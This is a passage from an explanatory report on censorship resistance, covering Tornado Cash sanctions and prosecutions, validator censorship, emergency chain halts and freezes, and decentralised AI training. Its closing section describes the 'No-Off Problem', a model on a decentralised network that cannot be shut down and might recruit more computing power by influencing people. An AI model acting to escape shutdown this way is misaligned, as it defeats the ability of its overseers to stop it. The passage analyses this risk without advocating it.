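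A few companies can therefore keep a transaction out of most blocks. Several relays announced that they would reject blocks containing sanctioned transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that at first more than 80% of builder-made blocks came through these relays. According to the handbook, 79% of all Ethereum blocks complied with the sanctions at the peak. That figure overstates how thoroughly the relays enforced the sanctions, because every one of them let some sanctioned transactions through. Ethereum's designers had hoped that separating block building from block proposing would make censorship harder, but blocks that validators built themselves were more likely to contain sanctioned transactions.

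Brownworth and colleagues followed 12 of the largest builders, who had made about 79% of the blocks in their sample. From September 2022, the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions rose. On August 17, 2023, a federal district court in Texas upheld the sanctions. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Among the 12, a single firm, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the transactions that were still included.

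The study concludes that builders had been waiting for legal clarity. That is plausible, but prosecutors announced charges against Storm and Semenov on August 23, six days after the ruling. Builders may have reacted to the prospect of prison as much as to the ruling, and weekly data can't show which mattered more.

Validators' behaviour hardly changed. The two largest, which together accounted for about 40% of blocks, took blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others never did. The two had no obvious financial reason to take them. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog by two of the study's researchers, reports that these blocks carried fees 15 to 23% lower than other blocks. The post infers that the large validators valued resistance to censorship for its own sake. But it compares blocks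 from different times, so it doesn't show that any validator turned down a better offer in order to include Tornado Cash transactions. Some may have just taken the highest bid regardless of what was in it.

### Why leaving a transaction out only delays it

Suppose the producers of a share c of blocks always leave a transaction out, and all the others include it as soon as they can. The sender has to wait for at least one block. With probability c that block omits the transaction, and the wait starts again. If W is the average wait in blocks, then W = 1 + cW, which gives

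average wait = 1/(1 − c)

At c = 80%, the average wait is five blocks. Ethereum has a twelve-second slot for each block, so that is one minute instead of twelve seconds. The chance that the transaction is still waiting after n blocks is c^n.

| Share of blocks that leave it out | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds | Practically zero |
| 80% | 1 minute | 1 in 70,000 |
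| 90% | 2 minutes | 1 in 190 |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 61% |

Even if Titan had been the only builder willing to include Tornado Cash transactions, its 10.6% of blocks would have kept the average wait under two minutes. Brownworth and colleagues cite measurements showing that the actual delays were on the order of seconds, a minor nuisance for someone laundering money. But keeping delays this short depended on a few builders. If Titan and the smaller builders had also refused these transactions, only validators who assembled their own blocks would have been left to include them.

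If 80% of block producers leave a transaction out of their own blocks, they delay it by less than a minute. Validators with 60% of the stake can exclude it permanently if they also reject other people's blocks, as a government could order them to do. If they refuse to vote for any block that contains a Tornado Cash transaction, or for any block built on top of such a block, the branch without the transaction gets the most votes and nodes drop the offending block, whatever fee the transaction offers.

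Brownworth and colleagues saw no effort by nodes to reject blocks containing sanctioned Tornado Cash transactions, and in that sense they describe every node as non-cooperative. They also point out that a duty to reject these blocks would be awkward. Nodes accept valid blocks mechanically, and every later payment builds on a record that includes the sanctioned transactions. A validator who had to avoid any contact with Tornado Cash would have to leave Ethereum.

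### Forced inclusion

Ethereum's developers have proposed taking this choice away from builders. Under their design, FOCIL ("fork-choice enforced inclusion lists"), the protocol picks 16 validators at random in every slot, and each publishes a list of waiting transactions. The next block must contain the valid transactions on those lists unless it runs out of room. Validators don't vote for a block that breaks this rule.

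One willing validator out of the 16 is then enough to list a transaction. If 80% of validators refuse to list it, the chance that all 16 refuse is 0.8^16, or about 3%, so the transaction nearly always gets into the next block. If 99% refuse, at least one of the 16 lists it in about 15% of slots, and the average wait is about 80 seconds instead of 20 minutes. This assumes the lists have space and validators enforce them. A majority willing to reject blocks could still exclude the transaction by ignoring the lists.

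FOCIL would also make it harder to comply with sanctions. An American validator could leave a forbidden transaction off its own list, but when proposing a block it would have to include the transactions other validators had listed or lose the slot's income.

Ethereum isn't using FOCIL yet. Developers have scheduled it for Hegotá, which follows the upgrade whose test they postponed in October 2026. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that validators will follow such rules when it costs them money. Over 90% of them voluntarily adopted MEV-Boost despite its known censorship risks. The paper proposes an alternative, FAIRFIL, which tries to make censorship more expensive by holding block producers accountable for the transactions they exclude.

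### Can a program be property?

Almeida and five other users sued the Treasury. They lost in the Texas court in August 2023 and appealed. On November 26, 2024, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled in their favour.

The case depended on the meaning of "property" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. Willett, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owning a thing includes being able to keep other people from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using the pools, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

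The Treasury replied that its own regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". The district court had accepted that the pools were contracts and compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner, who can change the stock or unplug it. He reasoned that a contract needs at least two parties, and that after 2020 the pools had no second party. He also rejected "services", because a service involves human effort and he considered the pools tools that people use to perform a service.

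The ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, or whether it had an interest in the pools. The ruling also does not protect contracts that somebody can still change or disconnect. Willett acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law had real disadvantages, but said that changing the law was up to Congress.

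This is a persuasive reading of the word "property", but it is much less relevant to whether sanctions on such a program can work. The ban on Americans using the pools did not depend on an owner's compliance, and weekly use fell by almost three quarters. Congress could forbid dealings with a listed program without classifying it as anyone's property.

The ruling also gives developers a reason to give up control. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) highlights the difference between contracts that an operator can modify and those that nobody can. Keeping an upgrade key as a safety measure may expose a program to sanctions, whereas destroying the key puts the program beyond their reach. This is a bad incentive when nobody yet knows what effects the program will have.

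The Treasury lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025. It said it had reviewed the "novel legal and policy issues" involved, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Builders no longer had that legal reason to exclude Tornado Cash transactions. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2025), kept the developer Semenov on its list under the North Korea programme, which shows that the government could still sanction a developer after lifting the sanctions on the code.

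### The developers in court

US authorities arrested Storm in August 2023 and charged him with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. In August 2025, after five days of deliberation, a Manhattan jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the other two charges.

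Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all counts, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. She heard the motion on April 9, 2026. Prosecutors had asked to retry the two undecided charges in October, but with the motion still pending, the retrial has moved to April 2027.

Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that Failla asked a prosecutor at the hearing whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said no, but when she asked whether maintaining it was, he suggested that it could be. "You were better off before you started talking," she told him, though she warned both sides not to read too much into her questions.

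That exchange was about the central issue in the case. Storm could not change the pools after 2020, but he and his partners still ran and updated the website that most people used to access them. The website prepared users' transactions and sent them to Ethereum through Infura, but never held their money.

Prosecutors argued that Storm had done much more than write code, because he had deployed, maintained and updated the service, and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* adds their claim that he helped money launderers and profited from them. Use collapsed after the website disappeared in August 2022, which gives this argument some force because it suggests the website was more than a convenience. The website also brought in ordinary users, whose deposits helped hide the stolen ether.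 Storm could have taken the website down or added checks to it at any time.

The defence replied that Tornado Cash was legal, and that keeping a legal service running for ordinary people does not make someone an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. It cited Cox v. Sony, the Supreme Court's March 2026 copyright ruling, for the principle that knowing about misuse does not prove intent to assist it. Prosecutors said that Cox bore "no resemblance" to this case. Amanda Tuminelli of the DeFi Education Fund, an industry group that supports Storm, complained that the government had misrepresented how a user interface works. The contracts also remained available without the website, and hackers skilled enough to rob an exchange could use them by typing commands. Closing or filtering the site might therefore have driven away honest users without stopping the Lazarus Group.

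The defence has the better argument about control of the money, because Storm could not take, freeze or return anyone's deposit, and closing the website would not have changed that. But he could decide whether most people had easy access to the program, and on that point prosecutors have the better argument. His limited control matters less to the laundering count, because someone can help a launderer without controlling the launderer's money. The harder issue there is what Storm intended. His limited control helps him more on the licensing count, which is about transmitting money, although the jury convicted him on that count and not on the others.

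The US government has been inconsistent about prosecuting developers. After the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a Justice Department official, said that writing code without malicious intent was not a crime. He also said the department would not authorise new prosecutions over truly decentralised services that merely automate transactions between users. Prosecutors in New York still sought to retry Storm. In February 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to protect developers from criminal prosecution.

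Courts have dealt more easily with mixers that have an operator. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

Pertsev's case was the first to reach a verdict. Dutch police arrested him in August 2022, the same month as the sanctions, and in May 2024 a court convicted him of laundering $2.2 billion. It sentenced him to 64 months in prison and ordered the seizure of a Porsche and €1.9 million in cryptocurrency. The judge found that Tornado Cash was "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals", according to Crypto Valley Journal.

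Pertsev appealed, and his lawyer has been considering whether the Fifth Circuit's ruling could help him. It may not help much, since it interprets one word in an American sanctions law and the Dutch charge was money laundering. The American and Dutch courts also treated the developers' decision to give up control very differently. The courts in Texas and New Orleans considered who could control the pools after 2020. The Dutch judges considered what Pertsev and his partners had chosen to build, and sentenced him to prison even though he could not change it afterwards.

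## Networks whose operators did stop them (2022–2026)

Ethereum's validators could have acted together to shut out Tornado Cash, but they never did. Operators of several other blockchains have acted together to stop a thief or fix a flaw, sometimes without a vote. Those blockchains run smart contracts much as Ethereum does, but far fewer people need to agree to halt the chain.

Some stoppages are accidents. On June 5, 2024, Cosmos Hub, the central chain in a family of proof-of-stake networks that share software, stopped for 4 hours and 41 minutes. Cosmos Hub (2024) traced the fault to a bug in an upgrade made earlier that day. The bug appeared when one validator replaced another in the active group. Because nobody chose to stop the chain, the episode is evidence about the quality of its software, whereas deliberate halts and freezes are better evidence of who controls a network.

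### Halting a whole chain

BNB Smart Chain is closely linked to the crypto exchange Binance. At about 6 p.m. New York time on October 6, 2022, an attacker used forged proofs to withdraw 2 million BNB tokens, worth about $560 million, from the chain's bridge, a program that moves tokens between chains. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* attributes the theft to a bug in how the bridge checked proofs. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, announced that he had asked all validators to suspend the chain (Fortune, 2022).

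Only 26 validators were active. According to BNB Chain (2022), staff contacted them one by one across different time zones, which delayed the halt. The chain was running again at about 06:40 UTC, less than nine hours after the theft (Cryptonewz, *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit*, 2022). It restarted with an update that fixed the vulnerability and froze the attacker's accounts. Most of the stolen tokens never left the network, and BNB Chain planned to ask validators over the following days to vote on whether to freeze them.

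In September 2026 Cosmos Hub's validators halted their chain in response to a theft on Neutron, a related chain in long-term maintenance. An attacker had spent $20,199 on Neutron voting tokens and used them to pass a proposal giving the attacker control of two programs that held about $9.3 million. The proposal was called "AI Agent Takeover", but the attacker had simply bought the votes. Neutron was paused. The attacker also had 1.2 million of Cosmos Hub's ATOM tokens, worth over $2.2 million, and the Hub's validators stopped block production so that the attacker couldn't move them. Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* reports that the attacker got away with only about 20% of the money. The halt also stopped everyone else's payments on the Hub for more than 24 hours.

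The validators halted the Hub again on November 30, this time to fix a flaw that nobody had exploited. Block production stopped at 22:51 UTC and resumed at 11:05 the next morning, once validators with at least 67% of the voting power had installed a patch. They held no vote, and they couldn't read the patch because the developers released it as a compiled program without source code. AltcoinLog's *Cosmos Hub restarts after 12-hour halt for binary-only security patch* (2026) explains that attackers can compare a published fix with the old version to find the flaw while most validators are still vulnerable.

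Attacks in August had shown why the order of these steps matters. The attackers exploited a bug in software that several Cosmos chains shared, and The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug behind a $5.7 million* (2026) counts six chains among the victims. One of them, KiiChain, complained that a partial fix had been public since August 19 without being clearly labeled a critical security update, and that the affected chains heard about it only two days later. KiiChain argued that an emergency halt would have contained the danger much faster than an upgrade, which validators have to review, test and install. Cosmos Labs, which is responsible for the shared software, eventually urged the chains it was in contact with to halt, according to CryptoPotato's *Cosmos Labs Urges EVM Chains to Halt*.

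Halting first and patching in secret is sensible security practice, but it meant that validators with over 90% of the Hub's voting power were soon running a program they had to trust. James Donald, one of Bitcoin's first critics, had feared that a government could get a "security update" past ordinary users in this way. Even the Hub's operators, who are professionals, could check only that the file they had downloaded was the one the developers had released, not what it did.

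### Freezing one account

A freeze does less damage to bystanders than a halt, because the chain keeps running. Sui, a blockchain with 113 validators, froze a thief's accounts in May 2025. The thief had exploited a fault in the code of Cetus, an exchange that runs as a set of programs on Sui, and taken about $223 million. Validators coordinated with the Sui Foundation and edited a configuration file so that their nodes rejected transactions from the thief's wallet. This froze $160 million and required neither a vote nor an upgrade, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*.

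They could act quickly because Sui's software already had a "deny list" of addresses to refuse. One commentator quoted in wublock's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* thought that without the list, calling even 113 validators one by one would have taken too long.

A deny list stops a thief from spending money but doesn't return it, since only the thief's key can authorise a transfer. To get around this, the Sui developer Mysten Labs proposed code that would let through a pre-chosen recovery transaction. This time validators voted, and those with 90.9% of the stake approved moving the money to a wallet with several keyholders, who would hold it until it was returned to users, according to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025). Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compared the decision with Ethereum's fork over The DAO.

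Arbitrum, one of Ethereum's layer 2 networks, gives emergency powers to a council of twelve. On Saturday, April 18, 2026, hackers stole about $292 million from a service called Kelp, and some of the ether ended up on Arbitrum. The council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, at 11:26 p.m. New York time on April 20. (Its own notice says April 21, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared an hour after the freeze, at 12:26 a.m. that day.)

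Messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum pass through a smart contract called the inbox, which records who sent them. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes three steps:

1. The council upgraded the inbox with a function that could send a message in somebody else's name.
2. It used this function to send a message that appeared to come from the thief and moved the ether to a holding address.
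3. It restored the original inbox.

All three steps happened in one indivisible action, so nobody else could use the function between them. Only another Arbitrum governance decision can release the ether.

The council used its powers again at 00:08 UTC on October 30, 2026, after the $6.3 billion theft from Binance. It froze 8,426 ether on Arbitrum and 74.6 million of the network's own ARB tokens. Stablecoin companies froze about $2.67 billion more. The thief still held over 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, according to an estimate in IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. No council had the power to freeze the ether that the thief held on Ethereum.

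The most systematic evidence on such interventions comes from *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), which covers 705 exploits between 2016 and 2026. According to a summary of its findings, *Legitimate Overrides*, small groups of keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an attack, while votes on the blockchain took days. The small groups also protected 2.5 times as much money, though they may have faced easier cases, so their speed may not explain the whole gap. People tried to protect 80.6% of the money at risk but recovered only 26.5%.

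Arbitrum's council took two days in April, much longer than that median. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) quotes a post by council member Griff Green describing "countless hours of debates" before the decision.

### The Nakamoto coefficient

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties who together could halt or control a network. Many proof-of-stake chains need a two-thirds majority of the stake to add any block, whereas Ethereum needs that majority only to finalise one. Parties with a third of the stake can therefore halt those chains, and parties with more than two thirds can decide what they record.

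Suppose twelve validators have 100 coins at stake between them.

| Validator | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 16 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Running total | 16 | 29 | 40 | 50 | 59 | 67 | 75 | 82 | 88 | 93 | 97 | 100 |

A and B have 29% of the stake, which isn't enough to halt the chain. With C they have 40%, so the coefficient for halting is three. The coefficient for control is six, because A to F together have 67%.

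If one company owns A, D and F, it has 34% of the stake and can halt the chain alone, so the first coefficient is one. The second falls to four, since the company needs only B, C and E to reach 67%. Counting validators instead of owners would still give three and six.

In August 2026, three entities together could have halted Cosmos Hub and sixteen could have controlled it, according to Cosmos Hub (2026). Its operators want to raise those numbers to at least seven and twenty. Arbitrum's council votes by member, not by stake, so the nearest equivalent to these thresholds is the nine signatures it needs to change the network's contracts. Any four members can block a change by refusing to sign.

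Cosmos Hub counts entities, so an owner running several validators counts once if the owner is known, but this doesn't account for influence. Active validators can join a shared channel by invitation, and nearly all of them install software from the same developers. When those developers asked for a halt or a patch, far more than three entities complied. Such a team may have no stake, in which case the coefficient doesn't include it.

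The coefficient can also make a network look easier to stop than it is. Three entities able to halt Cosmos Hub might refuse a government's order to do so, just as Ethereum's two largest validators kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. If they did comply, they could exclude one account or program without halting the whole chain. A third of the stake is enough to do either where every block needs two thirds of the votes, while excluding an account or program on Ethereum takes a majority.

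### Courts take an interest

Once a council has frozen money, other people can ask a court to decide what happens to it. LayerZero, the company whose technology connected Kelp to other chains, blamed North Korea for the April theft. Lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea then claimed the frozen ether. One of the lawyers, Charlie Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, told Arbitrum's token holders that a federal court in New York had authorised him to serve them with a restraining notice. The token holders still voted, with 90.96% in favour, to release the ether to a fund for the victims. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) warned that a court order of May 1 might block the transfer.

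The October freeze led to similar trouble when a court in Abu Dhabi issued an injunction on November 18 that named the Arbitrum Foundation among those holding assets from the Binance theft. Token holders had until December 4 to vote on a proposal to return the money to Binance, which forbade any transfer while a court order blocked it. Binance also promised to cover the council members' legal costs and liabilities without limit, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum DAO Vote Could Return 8,426 ETH and 74.56 Million ARB*.

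If a network's operators can intervene, courts can thus give them orders, and the operators need protection from lawsuits. The Fifth Circuit's ruling on Tornado Cash gave developers an incentive to give up control, and these legal risks strengthen it.

### Protection or nominal decentralisation

Defenders of these interventions point to the money they saved and argue that nobody was deceived. Replying to the Arbitrum Security Council's notice, one user called this "a feature WE ALL KNOW ABOUT". The council has also used its powers to keep the network open, repairing two flaws in September 2024 that could have stopped ordinary users from making transactions (Arbitrum Security Council, *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report*, 2024).

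Critics reply that a chain is decentralised in name only if a few people can take money out of an account. One commentator quoted by wublock wrote that most blockchains face similar trade-offs, but that users deserve the truth rather than a "fully decentralized" label. Robby Greenfield, who supported the April freeze, pointed out on Arbitrum's forum that the council had shown it could act in anyone's name, and that nothing limits this power to recovering stolen money. He and others wanted published rules on when the council may use this power.

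The defenders are right about the results, but all of these cases involved plain thefts or urgent repairs. They are weak evidence of how a council would respond to a government that wanted a lawful user's account frozen. The power that worries the critics is real, and it is useful to anyone trying to stop a harmful program. Even an immutable contract on Arbitrum depends on rules that nine people can change. But a program's author chooses where to deploy it, and code written for Arbitrum will generally also run on Ethereum, with higher gas fees. Emergency powers therefore work best against authors who did not expect them to be used.

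## Training and running AI models on decentralised networks (2022–2026)

Storing a large language model in an immutable contract on Ethereum, to put it beyond the reach of a council like Arbitrum's, would take far too much gas.

### The price of one word

A language model writes one token at a time. (A token here is a word or part of a word, and has nothing to do with cryptocurrency.) For each token, the computer has to multiply every weight by some number and add the result to a running total. *Opcodes for the EVM*, a reference table on Ethereum's website, prices an addition at 3 gas and a multiplication at 5, so each weight costs 8 gas. For a model with 70 billion weights:

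70 billion × 8 gas = 560 billion gas per token

The block limit was still 60 million gas in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories*. Generating one token would therefore fill 9,333 blocks, and nobody else could use Ethereum for those 31 hours. A 100-token answer would take more than four months. At a gas price of one billionth of an ether, each token would cost 560 ether.

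The planned limit of 200 million gas would cut the time to 2,800 blocks, or a little over nine hours per token. Ng reports in *Ethereum devs set Glamsterdam’s Hoodi rollout for mid-December after delays* that the developers have set the postponed test for December 15, and that the main network will follow in mid-January at the earliest. Wahrstätter (2025) explains in *Fusaka Update* that a separate rule caps a single transaction at 2²⁴ gas, or about 16.8 million. So the work for one token would have to be spread over some 33,400 transactions, with the contract saving its intermediate results after each one.

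These rough figures leave out fetching the weights from storage, which would add a great deal. However, Ethereum calculates with 256-bit numbers, and packing perhaps eight small weights into each might bring the arithmetic down to four hours per token. Validators can also raise the gas limit. The Block reported that the last increase took effect once more than half of them had signalled approval. But producing one token per block would require a limit more than 9,000 times higher, and every node would have to hold all the weights and repeat the whole calculation.

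Splitting the work among computers is far faster than having each of them repeat it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) cites Petals, which splits a model across volunteers' computers and has produced up to six tokens per second from a model with 70 billion weights. That is about 670,000 times the speed of the imagined contract.

Projects that combine AI with a blockchain therefore run the model on graphics processors (GPUs) elsewhere and use the chain for payment and coordination. One example is zkAPI, a payment system that the Ethereum Foundation helped to build and announced in October 2026. A customer deposits money in an Ethereum contract and uses zero-knowledge proofs, as Tornado Cash's users did, to pay for an online service anonymously. If the service is an AI model, the contract cannot stop the provider from switching it off. How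 well a model resists shutdown depends on who owns the processors and how many the model needs.

### Training with little communication

Training a model takes much more computing than producing a token. The training software gives the model a batch of text, works out how each weight should change so that the model predicts the text better, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this for many thousands of steps. To share the work, developers usually give each machine a copy of the model and part of the batch, and the machines average their proposed changes at every step.

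This works well inside a data centre, where connections are extremely fast. Over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second, training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had the machines work alone for much longer between exchanges. In their method, each "worker" is a machine or a cluster of machines, and a round has five steps:

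1. All workers start from the same weights.
2. Each trains its own copy on its own share of the data, typically for 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each subtracts its final weights from the starting weights.
4. The workers average these differences.
5. They subtract the average from the starting weights, with an adjustment called momentum that carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. The result is the starting point for the next round.

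Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and four workers finish with 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The differences are 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08, which average 0.09, so without momentum the new weight is 0.91. If earlier rounds also lowered this weight, momentum lowers it slightly further.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million weights over 128 rounds. Douillard and colleagues measured the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. It was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training that used the same amount of computing and exchanged data 500 times as often. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

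The method also suits ordinary internet connections because a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters if workers exchange data once in several hundred steps. Workers can use different types of chip, and training continues if some of them drop out for a while.

However, the largest model in these experiments had only 400 million weights, and later work has found that training becomes less efficient as workers are added. Epoch AI estimates that using eight workers instead of one wastes a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, 10,000 workers would need six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result. Even with 500 times less communication, the 5,000-year job would still take ten years, so large projects also have to compress what they send.

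### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, the company Covenant AI and researchers at Mila, a Canadian institute, described the largest test so far, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with a machine that had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips could contribute without approval.

Each contributor, or "peer", held a full copy of the model. A peer trained its copy alone for 20 minutes, completing 30 steps, and then exchanged model changes with the others for about 70 seconds. Its chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time.

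Peers compressed their changes to keep the exchange short. Each peer split its changes into groups of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each group. It rounded each of these to 2 bits and added 12 bits to identify its position in the group. This reduced each group from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896, a factor of 146. The peer kept most of what it had left out and added it to its changes in the next round.

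Lidin and colleagues give each node's connection as no more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. With 20 peers contributing, each has to download about 37 gigabytes per round, which takes about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. That is hard to reconcile with the reported 70 seconds. The figures fit much better if the limit applies to each of a peer's eight chips, giving the peer about 4 gigabits per second in all. The run did use the public internet, but probably with connections much faster than most homes have.

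Reports of the project correctly give both 20 and 70 as the number of participants. The system used work from at most 20 peers in any one round, and from 16.9 on average. An average of 24.4 peers were submitting work, so a replacement was usually ready when one left. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run. The true total may be higher, because the count relies on identity numbers that can pass from one owner to another.

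Open participation also attracts cheats, who might copy another peer's work or submit rubbish to collect the reward. A "validator" (which here scores training work rather than producing blocks) tested a sample of submissions by measuring how much each one improved the model. It also compared how much each one helped on the peer's assigned data and on other data. A peer whose work helped more on the other data had probably not trained on its assigned data, and received a negative score. The validator's scores determined whose changes went into the model.

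Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, scored 65.6 in the same comparison. Earlier models trained on decentralised networks did much worse. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, scored 32.7, and a checkpoint of the 40-billion-weight Consilience scored 24.2, about what guessing would achieve. Covenant-72B was behind LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, including HellaSwag, a measure of everyday reasoning (80.6 against 84.3), though Meta had trained its model on nearly twice as much text. Strangers can evidently train a respectable model together over the internet, but Covenant-72B only roughly matched a company's model from three years earlier.

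### A model that no contributor holds

Few people own eight B200 GPUs, but *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training models on smaller machines. Pluralis Research used it to train a language model with 8.6 billion weights. Such a model processes text in successive layers, which Pluralis divided into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held only one stage. Separate programs called trainers passed a piece of text through one machine in each stage, then went back through the stages so that each machine could work out the changes to its weights.

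Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes took part in the training run, most of them with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Several machines held each stage of the model, so when one did not respond, the trainer used another. Training was 63% as efficient as a conventional data-centre run. Tests on a smaller model suggested that training suffers when fewer than about 85% of machines successfully average their weights.

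The two projects kept different functions in central hands.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | At least 70, each with eight or more data-centre chips | 330 nodes, mostly with consumer GPUs |
| What each one held | The whole model | One of seven stages |
| Admission | Open, but a validator chose whose work counted | Open, through a single program that admitted machines and assigned their stages |
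| Exchange of weights | Through storage run by the company Cloudflare | Through Pluralis's own nodes |
| Payment and coordination | The Bittensor blockchain | No blockchain in the training system |

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use "decentralised" only for training on contributed computers without a central coordinator. They call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, as several large AI companies already do. By that definition, neither project was fully decentralised. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge this about their own project, which needed specific Pluralis nodes, although they want a later version to work without them.

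Pluralis also says that no single party ever held all the weights. This is true of ordinary contributors, but the company's own nodes averaged the weights in every stage and saved copies to cloud storage, so Pluralis seems to have had all of them. A court could have stopped the run with an order to Pluralis. Covenant-72B would have been harder to stop completely, because every peer had a full copy of the model, but an order to Cloudflare or the validator's operator would have interrupted training.

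### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than the leading models at the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier decentralised projects.

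Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that if both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five and a half years. It doubts that this will happen within the decade, because someone would have to supply the chips.

Epoch AI looked at two precedents to judge how many chips a network could attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak in 2020, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation in a hundred days. The equipment and sites used for Bitcoin mining are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly one large AI data centre. Epoch AI concluded from these comparisons that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present size, and that the current growth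 might last three to six years.

The second conclusion looks too generous. If training runs grow 20-fold a year, they reach 50 times their present size in 16 months and 5,000 times in less than three years. To catch up in five and a half years, they would have to grow about 14 million-fold, far more than either precedent supports. Epoch AI therefore has better grounds for doubt than its own figures for the length of the boom suggest.

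Long had earlier used Bitcoin to reach a more optimistic conclusion. He compared Bitcoin's average electricity use in 2022, about 17 gigawatts, with 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. He inferred that a network that paid its contributors could gather far more computing power than any company. But AI chips cost far more than mining machines that use the same power, and mining machines can't train models. The equipment in the whole Bitcoin network costs about as much as one data centre. Long's comparison does show how much equipment strangers will buy if a protocol pays them.

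A decentralised group can also avoid most of the work by starting from somebody else's published model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B and used more than 800 nodes to improve its reasoning. Most of the nodes only had to generate answers, which requires little communication, and other machines used those answers to train the model. Kryś and colleagues think such later stages of training suit decentralised networks particularly well, though they cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than QwQ-32B.

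### The No-Off Problem

Long, who works at Pluralis, wrote in 2024 about what would follow if such networks succeeded. He imagines thousands of people training and then running a model together and sharing the income. A few people can cut the power to a company's data centre, but a model on such a network would keep working as long as enough machines stayed online to hold it. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his proposal.

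Money makes the problem worse because participants earn more from a more useful model and so lose more by leaving. Newcomers would also have to turn down the income, or they would replace those who left. Long adds that a model able to influence people could recruit more computing power even if it were not self-aware.

Long describes sabotaging the training as an emergency measure. If the network checks participants' work only occasionally and relies on the threat of fines, an outsider with enough money could keep joining and submitting bad updates until the training failed. Near-perfect checks that took little computation would prevent this, and Long thinks physically disrupting the network's communications might then be the only option left. Even successful sabotage would not affect a version of the model that participants had already finished and saved.

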